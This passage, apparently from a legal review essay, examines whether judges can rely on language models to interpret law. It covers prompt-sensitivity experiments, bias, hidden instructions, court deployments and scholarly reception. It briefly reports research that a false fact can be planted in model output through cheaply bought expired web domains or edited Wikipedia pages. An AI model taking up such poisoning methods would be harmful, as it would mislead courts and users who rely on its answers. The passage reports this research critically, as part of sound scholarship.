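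Coan and Surden ask which of the two answers a judge should treat as the model's real one. A judge could keep the first answer, or give the model only the counterarguments in the parties' briefs, but they think both options are arbitrary. The second seems less arbitrary than they suggest, because judges also rely heavily on the parties for arguments, and each side gets to file a brief.

Coan and Surden call their simulation illustrative and "not a robust experiment". They say a robust one would have supplied the briefs and run hundreds or thousands of queries at different randomness settings. In defense of their simulation, they say that a judge experimenting in chambers would probably do something just as simple.

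Chatbot memory could distort a judge's experiment in a way Coan and Surden's own experiment did not test. Some chatbots store facts about their users and draw on them later. Coan and Surden imagine an originalist judge whose chatbot has recorded that preference and starts giving originalist answers to questions that mention no method. The judge might take this as confirmation.

### The same question, asked slightly differently

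The strongest evidence of instability comes from researchers who reran other people's experiments. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue that generative interpretation has to close two gaps before courts can use it. The reliability gap is that nobody has shown that its results are consistent and reproducible. The epistemic gap is that nobody has shown that the results measure what words mean to people, and this gap would remain even if the results were reliable. They give the example of a survey that asks people who eat breakfast cereal for the surface temperature of the sun, which could have a huge sample and a rigorous protocol and still be worthless.

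They chose most of their test cases from Arbel and Hoffman's *Generative Interpretation* because they consider it the most careful work on the other side. One case concerns a prenuptial agreement that measured the length of a marriage up to the day either spouse filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew, and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. Arbel and Hoffman put the question to an OpenAI model and looked at the probabilities it assigned to the next word. It gave "second" nearly 95 percent, more than 100 times the probability of "first".

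OpenAI has since withdrawn that model. When Grimmelmann and colleagues put the same question to the replacement OpenAI recommended, "first" was more than twice as likely as "second". That result depended on how the model happened to phrase its sentence. "First" was twice as likely when the model was completing "the ___ filing", but "second" was five times as likely when it was completing "the date of the ___ filing".

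They also posed the question as multiple choice. GPT-3.5 chose option A with 91 percent probability whether A was the first filing or the second. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the probabilities were 96 and 94 percent. A judge who gave both models the filings in the same order would probably have found that they agreed, because both favored option A whichever filing it was.

According to a footnote in the article, however, the order of the options had less effect on better models. Claude 3 Opus, the most capable of the Claude 3 models, favored the second filing in either order, with probabilities of 90 and 100 percent. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also seemed less sensitive to order, but their answers varied with the spouses' names, which fewer users would think to check. They avoided committing to an answer about 80 percent of the time when Mark was paying Jennie, but only about half the time when Jennie was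 paying Mark.

Grimmelmann and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 Newsom's two questions and got the opposite answer to his, that installing an in-ground trampoline is not typically landscaping. In a chat, the model's first answer becomes part of the prompt for its second, so a chance difference in wording can affect the second answer even if English speakers would consider it irrelevant to trampolines. The ratio of "yes" to "no" on the trampoline rose by 71.4 percent if the model's definition of landscaping ended its list of examples with "or other elements" rather than "or other features", and fell by 29.8 percent if the definition contained the phrase "ordinary meaning".

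Technical settings can also change the answer. For a case about whether "flood" covers man-made disasters, Arbel and Hoffman used the strings of numbers by which models represent text to measure how close an insurance clause was to various causes of flooding. Grimmelmann and colleagues report that the outcome changed with choices that a judge would have no legal reason to make one way or the other, such as the reference point for measuring the distance.

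In March 2025, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman asked two models the trampoline question again, ten times each, for their paper *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*. GPT-4 answered "yes" eight times and leaned toward "yes" twice. Google's Gemini 1.5 leaned "no" all ten times, and nine of its answers included the phrase "generally not considered 'landscaping'". Newsom had received a noncommittal answer from Bard, the Google model that Gemini replaced three months before *Snell* came out.

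Nielsen and colleagues attribute the differing answers to both the choice of model and the randomness within each model. Their figures point mostly to the choice of model, because each model was quite consistent with itself. Asking the same question ten times, as Newsom did in *Deleon*, is therefore a weak precaution. A judge who did so with only GPT-4 would have been reassured, and so would a judge who used only Gemini, but they would have gotten opposite answers. Newsom also used three models in *Deleon*, which is the better precaution. The rerun differed slightly from his original test, since it appears to have asked about the trampoline without first asking for a definition, and the wording of that definition can sway the answer.

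Nielsen and colleagues think the chat window encourages mistakes because it presents one answer from one model and makes comparing answers laborious. They recommend tools that send many versions of a question to several models, save all the answers, and display them together. A judge would then be more likely to notice how the answers vary, but would still have to decide what to do about it.

### Two thousand paraphrases

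All of these tests used a handful of questions, but Jonathan Choi studied rewording on a much larger scale. Arbel and Hoffman had used only 20 paraphrases for each of their contract scenarios. According to *Not ready for the bench* (2025), Choi generated 2,000 for each and found the models unreliable, in ways that varied with the model, how its developer had trained it, and how the researcher converted its output into an answer.

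A larger set of paraphrases is more likely to reveal rare reversals. If one paraphrase in 50 reverses the answer, a set of 20 will contain no such paraphrase about two times in three, while a set of 2,000 should contain about 40. A lawyer who wanted a particular answer could generate 2,000 versions as easily as Choi did and submit one that produced it.

Kieffaber (2025), in *LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead*, accepts Choi's finding and offers a rival product, an AI arbitration system called Arbitrus. Kieffaber, a former clerk to Newsom, helped build Arbitrus and describes it as a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a set of categories. He and his co-authors report that it gave perfectly consistent answers in a small version of Choi's test, which they call the defining test for a judge. But a program that ruled for the defendant in every case would also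 pass, and three of the models that Purushothama and colleagues tested did much the same.

In Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?*, Carissa Chen describes an "ordinary reader test" that involved more than 800,000 queries to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. She concludes that the models fail it because of "inherently random and arbitrary choices within their design". She also cites work by Google researchers suggesting that someone could plant a false fact in a model's output by spending as little as $60 on expired web domains, or by editing Wikipedia entries in Slovak. If a few well-placed pages are enough, the size of the training data, which reassured Newsom, offers little protection.

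### Steadier than judges

Other experiments seem to point the opposite way. In one, the war crimes appeal, Posner and Saran compared GPT-4o with 31 federal judges from the earlier study. The four versions of the case varied how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o's decisions, unlike the judges', did not depend on sympathy for the defendant.

The 2026 paper *Silicon Formalism* tested GPT-5 against 61 federal judges. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the case involved a passenger injured in a car accident while getting a ride from a friend. The court had to decide which state's law applied. Posner and Saran varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the governing law was a rule or a standard. A rule might require the law of the state where the accident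 happened, while a standard might leave the judge to weigh which state has the most significant relationship to the dispute.

GPT-5 followed the law every time, under both the rule and the standard. The judges followed it somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard, though the difference was not statistically significant. In an April 2026 lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, Posner said the judges reached inconsistent outcomes and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

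A perfect score requires a right answer to score against. Posner and Saran must have had one in mind for each version, even under the standard, so the experiment measured how reliably GPT-5 found an answer already settled by law. That ability is valuable, and many real cases require nothing more. But we can learn little from the result about *Dobbs*, where the Justices disagreed about which method to use.

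Sentencing leaves more room for choice. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compares GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did. We should expect this, because a hundred answers from one model are more like one judge sentencing the same person a hundred times than like a hundred judges each sentencing that person once. Less variation would help defendants, whose punishment now depends partly on which judge they get, but a model that was too harsh would give every defendant a harsh sentence.

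Posner and Saran (2025) recommend using AI to support human judges rather than to reproduce what they do. The recommendation appears in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a blog summary that Claude wrote and Posner and Saran lightly edited. Posner said in his lecture that in evenly balanced cases he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it".

### Clear rules and open questions

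These findings are compatible, because a small change in wording matters only when the answer is close. A trivial change in the definition of landscaping increased the ratio of "yes" to "no" by 71.4 percent. If a model starts with a 40 percent chance of answering "yes", the same increase in the ratio raises that chance to about 53 percent, making "yes" the likelier answer. If it starts at 2 percent because a clear rule points to "no", the chance rises to just over 3 percent, and a user would almost never notice.

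Grimmelmann and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their multiple-choice results. When both options are reasonable readings of the text, meaning does little to predict which one comes next, so formatting and other irrelevant features have more influence. GPT-5 can therefore apply a choice-of-law rule without error, while its answer to a question the law does not settle still depends on how the user words it. A stronger model should make fewer mistakes about what the law requires, but that does not help when the law requires no particular answer.

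Judges will probably ask models about the close questions. Newsom turned to ChatGPT only after hours with dictionaries hadn't settled the matter. Nielsen and colleagues suspect that judges will typically use AI this way, even though most scholars expect it to be most useful in routine cases. A model can also sound as fluent and confident about a question that could go either way as about a filing deadline, so judges can't tell from its tone that a question is close.

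Coan and Surden recommend asking a question in several ways to see whether the answer changes. If it flips when the user swaps two names or reorders the options, the model has no firm answer, and the judge should not cite it as evidence for either side. The judge learns less from a stable answer, because the model may be applying a settled rule or may have acquired a stable preference in training. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 each gave a stable answer about the trampoline, and at least one of them was a poor guide to what people mean by "landscaping".

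## Bias, opacity and accountability, and how scholars received the article

A model that gives the same answer every time can still favor one side of a constitutional dispute, and the judge and the parties may be unable to see why. Coan and Surden treat bias and opacity as technical limits that judges need to understand. Other writers think this is not enough, because a judge must answer for reasons that a private company's software may have supplied.

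### Bias and the choice of a baseline

Coan and Surden trace bias mainly to training. If a company's training texts are skewed or neglect some perspectives, the model's answers can be skewed in the same way. Each company also tunes its model on its own sample answers, which may skew the model further. In a footnote, they add that calling a view underrepresented requires some idea of how much representation it should have, and that in constitutional law any such baseline is a value judgment.

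A company that wanted its model to be fair about gun rights would have to decide whose opinions the model should reflect, and more data would not settle that question. Choosing judges, law professors or the general public would probably produce a different model each time. An originalist might prefer the public of 1791, but would then have to decide whether that public included people who could not vote.

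For ordinary meaning, the obvious baseline seems to be how people actually talk. Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, collect evidence that models often fail to match people. Santurkar and co-authors, for instance, found that models' answers to political survey questions leaned left and represented people over 65 poorly. Pruss and Allen also point out that a model that matched public attitudes exactly would reproduce the public's prejudices, and a court could hardly call the result objective.

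*LLMs on Trial* (2025) tested 16 models for bias in judicial decisions. The bias was most pronounced when the researchers varied demographic details. Less consistent answers were associated with less bias, perhaps because random variation obscures any systematic preference. If so, a court that reduces the randomness to get repeatable answers, as one of Newsom's clerks did, may also get the model's full bias. Bias did not differ significantly with a model's size or release date, at least up to mid-2025.

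### What the judge cannot see

Companies add hidden instructions before a user's prompt. These instructions differ between companies, but they give the model basic facts such as the date and its own name, and tell it to avoid harmful output. Some systems also fetch outside documents and add them to the prompt without clearly telling the user. A model's name can mislead too, since by Coan and Surden's count OpenAI had released at least five distinct versions of "GPT-4" in about a year and a half. Stored memories of the user can also change the answers, as in their example of the originalist judge.

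All this weakens Newsom's argument that models are transparent because a judge can publish the questions and answers. Someone who typed his published prompt into the same chatbot might get a different answer, with no way to find out why. A court could solve part of the problem by requiring a fixed version of the model, with no memory and with instructions the court can read.

It could not fix the opacity of the model itself. Research that Coan and Surden cite indicates that neither a model's explanation of its answer nor the confidence level it reports reliably reflects how the answer arose, though the explanation will nearly always sound plausible. If so, a judge learns little by asking a model how confident it is. For the same reason, Coan and Surden could only guess why the models in their simulation ruled against affirmative action when deciding as originalists.

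Human judges can be opaque too. The legal realist Jerome Frank thought that judges often decide on a hunch and leave its real sources out of the opinion. But a judge who publishes a reason is held to it, because lawyers will quote it in later cases, whereas a model's explanation commits no one until a judge adopts it.

### Deciding first and finding reasons later

Grimmelmann and colleagues argue that people usually accept judicial opinions because they believe a judge reasoned from legal sources to a conclusion. A language model can produce text that reads the same way without that reasoning. They worry that the quality of an opinion's prose therefore no longer provides evidence of the reasoning behind it, as it once did to some extent. They take no position on whether a machine could have the moral faculties that judging may require.

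Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, describe what is arguably the first systematic use of a language model to write judicial opinions, at a court in Shenzhen, in southern China. The judge makes an initial decision, the model writes reasons for it, and the judge revises them. This keeps a human formally accountable, consistent with the position of Liu Guixiang, a judge on China's highest court, that humans must make final decisions (Yoo, 2025, *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts*).

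But writing out the reasons also tests the decision. A judge who cannot make the argument for a result work may change the result. A model that can write a fluent argument for either side removes that test. Liu and Li suggest that the process may reinforce what judges already believe, although their experiment with real judges gave mixed evidence.

Judges may also have little time for revision. *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026) reports that the city's judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, or about three every working day. That was 249 more than the year before. The figures come from the court that built the AI system, and they do not show how much of the increase was due to AI. Dozens more Chinese cities are due to adopt the system.

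The same risk arises when a judge tells a law clerk who should win and asks for a draft. Coan and Surden would accept the clerk's draft and the model's on the same terms. But as Grimmelmann and colleagues summarize Bridget Dooling's work, officials have a "duty to reason" that limits how much they may delegate to other people as well as to AI. On that view, the comparison with clerks does not justify using a model and raises doubts about delegating to clerks too.

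### The dog in the hot car

American judges have mostly discussed these problems in the abstract, but in the District of Columbia Court of Appeals' *Ross v. United States* (2025), two judges consulted ChatGPT and disagreed. Niya Ross had left her dog in a parked car for more than an hour on a 98-degree day, with the windows open a few inches. A trial judge convicted her of animal cruelty. The appeals court reversed the conviction in February because the prosecution had not proved how hot the car was or that the dog had shown signs of distress. Judge Vijay Shanker wrote for the majority that common knowledge could not replace that evidence.

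Judge Joshua Deahl, dissenting, thought it could. He asked ChatGPT whether it was harmful to leave a dog in a car under those conditions, and the answer was an unqualified yes. He then asked about a German shepherd left outdoors for five hours at 25 degrees, the facts of an older case in which the court had reversed a conviction. The answer amounted to "it depends". Deahl took the contrast as support for treating the two cases differently.

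The majority also queried ChatGPT about an earlier case, in which the court had held that a jury could not simply assume that a ten-year-old car was worth $1,000. ChatGPT's response was that the car was probably worth that much, but certainty beyond a reasonable doubt depended on other facts. This was much like the court's ruling, according to the National Law Review. Deahl reported that when he asked whether the danger to the dog was clear beyond a reasonable doubt, ChatGPT's answer was yes.

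Each side got an answer that helped it. Deahl's main question mentioned the open windows but not shade, though the judges disagreed about how much shade the car was in. ChatGPT could not resolve that dispute. The answer also included the claim that a car can pass 120 degrees within minutes on such a day, which Ross's lawyer had no chance to challenge at trial. The majority cited websites about shade and dogs' coats but declined to vouch for them, because testing at trial might have debunked them.

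Deahl was cautious too. As Grimmelmann and colleagues note, he wrote that ChatGPT is "definitely not" a good proxy for common knowledge, and he relied more on an experienced animal control officer who had testified that the dog could have died. They also observe that his question was about how the world works, not how to interpret a text. A judge who starts by asking what a word means can easily move on to asking about the facts.

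Judge John Howard joined the majority and wrote separately about AI. He approved of both colleagues' experiments because they involved "no delegation of decision-making". He also warned that relying on a biased system could breach a judge's duty of impartiality, and that ignorance of the technology would be a poor defense given the duty of competence. His greatest concern was security. The court announces which judges will hear a case only a week before argument. A judge who uploads the briefs before then to a tool that trains on its users' data could reveal the assignment, and one who drafts with it could leak the decision.

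Howard drew partly on his work on an AI task force that the D.C. courts set up in March 2024. He also pointed to the National Center for State Courts, which runs a policy consortium on AI with the Thomson Reuters Institute. In Judicature, a judge describes trying generative AI to summarize evidence and draft factual findings, and gives a similar warning about confidential data.

### Coan and Surden's advice to judges

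Coan and Surden's remedy is "AI literacy". They advise judges to use the most capable models available, having met several people who dismissed AI after trying a weaker free version. They also advise judges to give the model the relevant statute, precedents and briefs, ask each question in several ways, request competing perspectives, and have the model state any value, policy or legal assumptions behind its answer. In their view, judges should also check the output before relying on it.

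Asking for competing perspectives is probably the most useful of these habits. A judge who did so in the Third Amendment example would have seen both readings of "soldier" and known there was a choice to make. Supplying documents should reduce factual errors, but Howard worries about confidentiality, which Coan and Surden's list of practices does not mention. They do warn that added material can tilt an answer. Even a sentence saying that originalism is only one of several methods might make the answer more originalist.

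Coan and Surden defend asking a model for its assumptions even if its explanations are unreliable. They argue that models are fairly good at identifying some of the assumptions in an answer, although such a list does not describe how the model produced the answer. That seems right, because a judge can check the list against the answer, which nobody can do with a claim about what caused the answer. If the model lists a literal reading of "soldier", the judge can reread the answer to see whether it relies on that reading.

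None of this shows the judge what is in the training data or the hidden instructions. Comparing models from several companies would expose some of their differences, but not a bias they all share. The advice to use the most capable model does little for fairness if larger and newer models are no less biased, as *LLMs on Trial* found.

There is now good evidence that training changes how judges use these tools. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with Pakistan's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on the country's statutes and court rulings. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The first got JudgeGPT and training designed for it, the second got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course. At the start, about a quarter of the judges said they were familiar with large language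 models.

Judges with the targeted training used JudgeGPT about four times as much as those with the general course. They more often asked it to help improve or summarize text and less often asked it open-ended legal questions, where errors are harder to catch. At the typical level of exposure, a district resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, a rise of 6.3 percent. Appeals fell slightly, and Mehmood and colleagues found little sign that the judges' writing had become more biased about religion or gender.

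This supports Coan and Surden's belief that judges need instruction as well as access. But it is less informative about their advice on hard questions, because the training helped partly by steering judges away from open-ended legal queries. An appeal rate is also a crude measure of quality, since it would not reflect a value choice that neither side noticed.

### Would a well-trained judge be enough?

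Pruss and Allen think the problem goes deeper than misuse. They argue that even if a model could predict very accurately how ordinary people would understand a legal text, which most critics dispute, a judge still could not let the prediction decide the case.

Part of their argument concerns context. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court had to decide whether a 1964 law against firing people because of their sex protects gay and transgender employees. Justices Neil Gorsuch and Samuel Alito both claimed to follow the text as people would have understood it in 1964, but reached opposite conclusions. Alito thought it mattered that hardly anyone in 1964 would have expected the law to protect these employees. Gorsuch thought those expectations could not override the law's words. The Justices could have used a model to learn what people believed in 1964, but they would still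 have had to decide whether those beliefs counted.

Pruss and Allen also deny that ordinary meaning is a pre-existing fact that researchers can measure. Textualists usually define it as what the words convey to reasonable people, and deciding what is reasonable takes judgment. Researchers who adjust their prompts until a model reproduces an earlier survey have already decided that the survey is right.

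The last step is about legitimacy. The Constitution gives judges the job of deciding cases, and a judge who handed a decision to an opinion poll, or to a model standing in for one, would be abandoning that job. Pruss and Allen compare this to deciding by coin flip, which would also remove the judge's personal bias. The Berkman Klein Center's summary of the paper describes the argument as an objection to methods that "truncate the possibility of human discretion". AI literacy doesn't answer the objection, which would apply even to an expert judge with a flawless model.

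The coin is an unfair comparison, though, because a poll, unlike a coin, can be evidence of something the law makes relevant. Courts already accept consumer surveys in trademark cases, as Grimmelmann and colleagues discuss, and nobody thinks the judges in those cases have stopped judging. If an insurance policy under Alabama law means what ordinary people would take it to mean, a judge needs evidence of what they think. The objection is much stronger for constitutional cases, where judges disagree about whether public understanding should control the result at all.

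Pruss and Allen would let a judge treat a model's account of the word "vehicle" as flawed evidence, no more definitive than a dictionary. But they say the judge must never ask the model whether a parent who took a stroller into the park broke a rule against vehicles. Newsom similarly said, in a debate that Harvard Law School reported, that judges should not ask ChatGPT to answer the question presented in the case, partly because of the "ick factor". In practice, it is hard to separate defining a term from deciding a case. Once the models had defined "physically restrained" for Newsom, there was little left to decide about Deleon's robbery.

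Coan and Surden set aside the question of whether judging must be human. They refer readers to Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, who argue that, in some contexts, those who exercise judgment should themselves be vulnerable to it. A human judge could one day be a defendant, unlike a language model. Their argument is about fairness between people, and it would hold even if the model's decisions were better.

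### How scholars received the article

The earliest response in print came from the law review itself, in executive editor Natalie Tiggleman's *Foreword* (2025) to the issue. She compares AI to Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library, which holds every possible book and therefore endless nonsense along with every truth. She writes that Coan and Surden "admonish us all against searching for Truth within AI's controlled chaos". This description reflects their warning about hard cases but overstates their pessimism, since they also expect models to handle many routine cases well. A foreword is also meant to introduce the work in an issue, not to test it.

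The article has few confirmed scholarly citations. The clearest are by Pruss and Allen, whose paper cites it several times with approval. They rely on it for the claim that a model moves subjective judgment elsewhere, such as to the developers' design decisions, without eliminating it. They also quote its point that deciding how to word a prompt raises most of the old questions about interpretation.

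In that quotation they replace "constitutional theory" with "[legal interpretive] theory", which extends the claim to statutes and contracts. Coan and Surden might well agree with the broader claim, but their argument was about the Constitution, where judges disagree most about method.

Elsewhere Pruss and Allen list the article among works holding that language models are more value-laden and less transparent than corpus linguistics. That description fits Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert, whom they cite in the same sentence, better than it fits Coan and Surden, who think a model offers a judge more than a corpus search does. Both pairs hold that judgment is unavoidable, but Pruss and Allen infer that models should never decide the core question in a case, while Coan and Surden would consider letting them do so where the answer is routine. A handful of citations in one paper don't show how much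 influence the article has had more widely.

Other scholars have reached related conclusions on the same question, though not necessarily in response to Coan and Surden. Miller considers widespread use of models for interpreting texts undesirable for now, but expects it to grow and so recommends best practices. *The Dead Law Theory*, as excerpted by the Living Library, blames originalism, arguing that it was already simulating meaning before computers arrived. Coan and Surden do not make this accusation.
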